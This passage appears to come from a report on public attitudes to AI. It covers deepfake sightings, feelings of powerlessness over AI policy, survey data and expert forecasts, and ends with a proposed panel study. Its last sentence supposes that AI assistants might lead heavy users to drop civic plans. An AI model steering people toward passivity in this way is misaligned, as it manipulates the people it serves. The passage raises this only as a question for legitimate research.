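Far more people report seeing fakes than asking for voting advice. Cooke (2026) reports that 30% of 2,005 UK adults said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated content about a candidate or politician, in a poll conducted between 30 April and 6 May and described in Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026). People can miss good fakes and mistake real footage for fake, so the poll measures what they think they saw. It is also weak evidence about pivotal people, since nobody has run a comparable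 poll of officials, journalists or AI company staff.

### Whether people think they can influence AI

People might also stay passive because they believe they can't influence AI's course. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 UK adults, found overwhelming support for more active regulation. But Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." She has an opinion but seems to feel that it doesn't matter. She was only one focus group participant, though, and the survey measured support for regulation more directly than it measured this feeling.

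The Pew Research Center came closer to measuring the feeling itself. In August 2024, it asked 5,410 American adults how much control they had over whether AI is used in their lives. Little or none, said 59%, and 55% wanted more control. But the question was about people's own lives, and someone who can't avoid her bank's chatbot may still believe that voters can make the government regulate AI companies.

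Some experts expect resignation to spread. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, the entrepreneur Rosalie Day predicts that most people will respond to AI with "a despondent shrug". In the same collection, the futurist Jamais Cascio expects most people to put up with mediocre AI, but he also thinks its failings might provoke a backlash. These are forecasts by people who were asked about resilience, not measurements of public attitudes.

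Researchers could test whether using AI makes people feel more powerless by surveying the same people several times. They could ask whether participants think ordinary citizens can influence AI policy, how often they use chatbots, and whether they have contacted a representative, joined a campaign or raised a concern at work in the past year. They should also ask about anything participants considered doing and then dropped. If heavy users became more likely than similar light users to drop their plans, researchers would have reason to examine what their assistants had told them.
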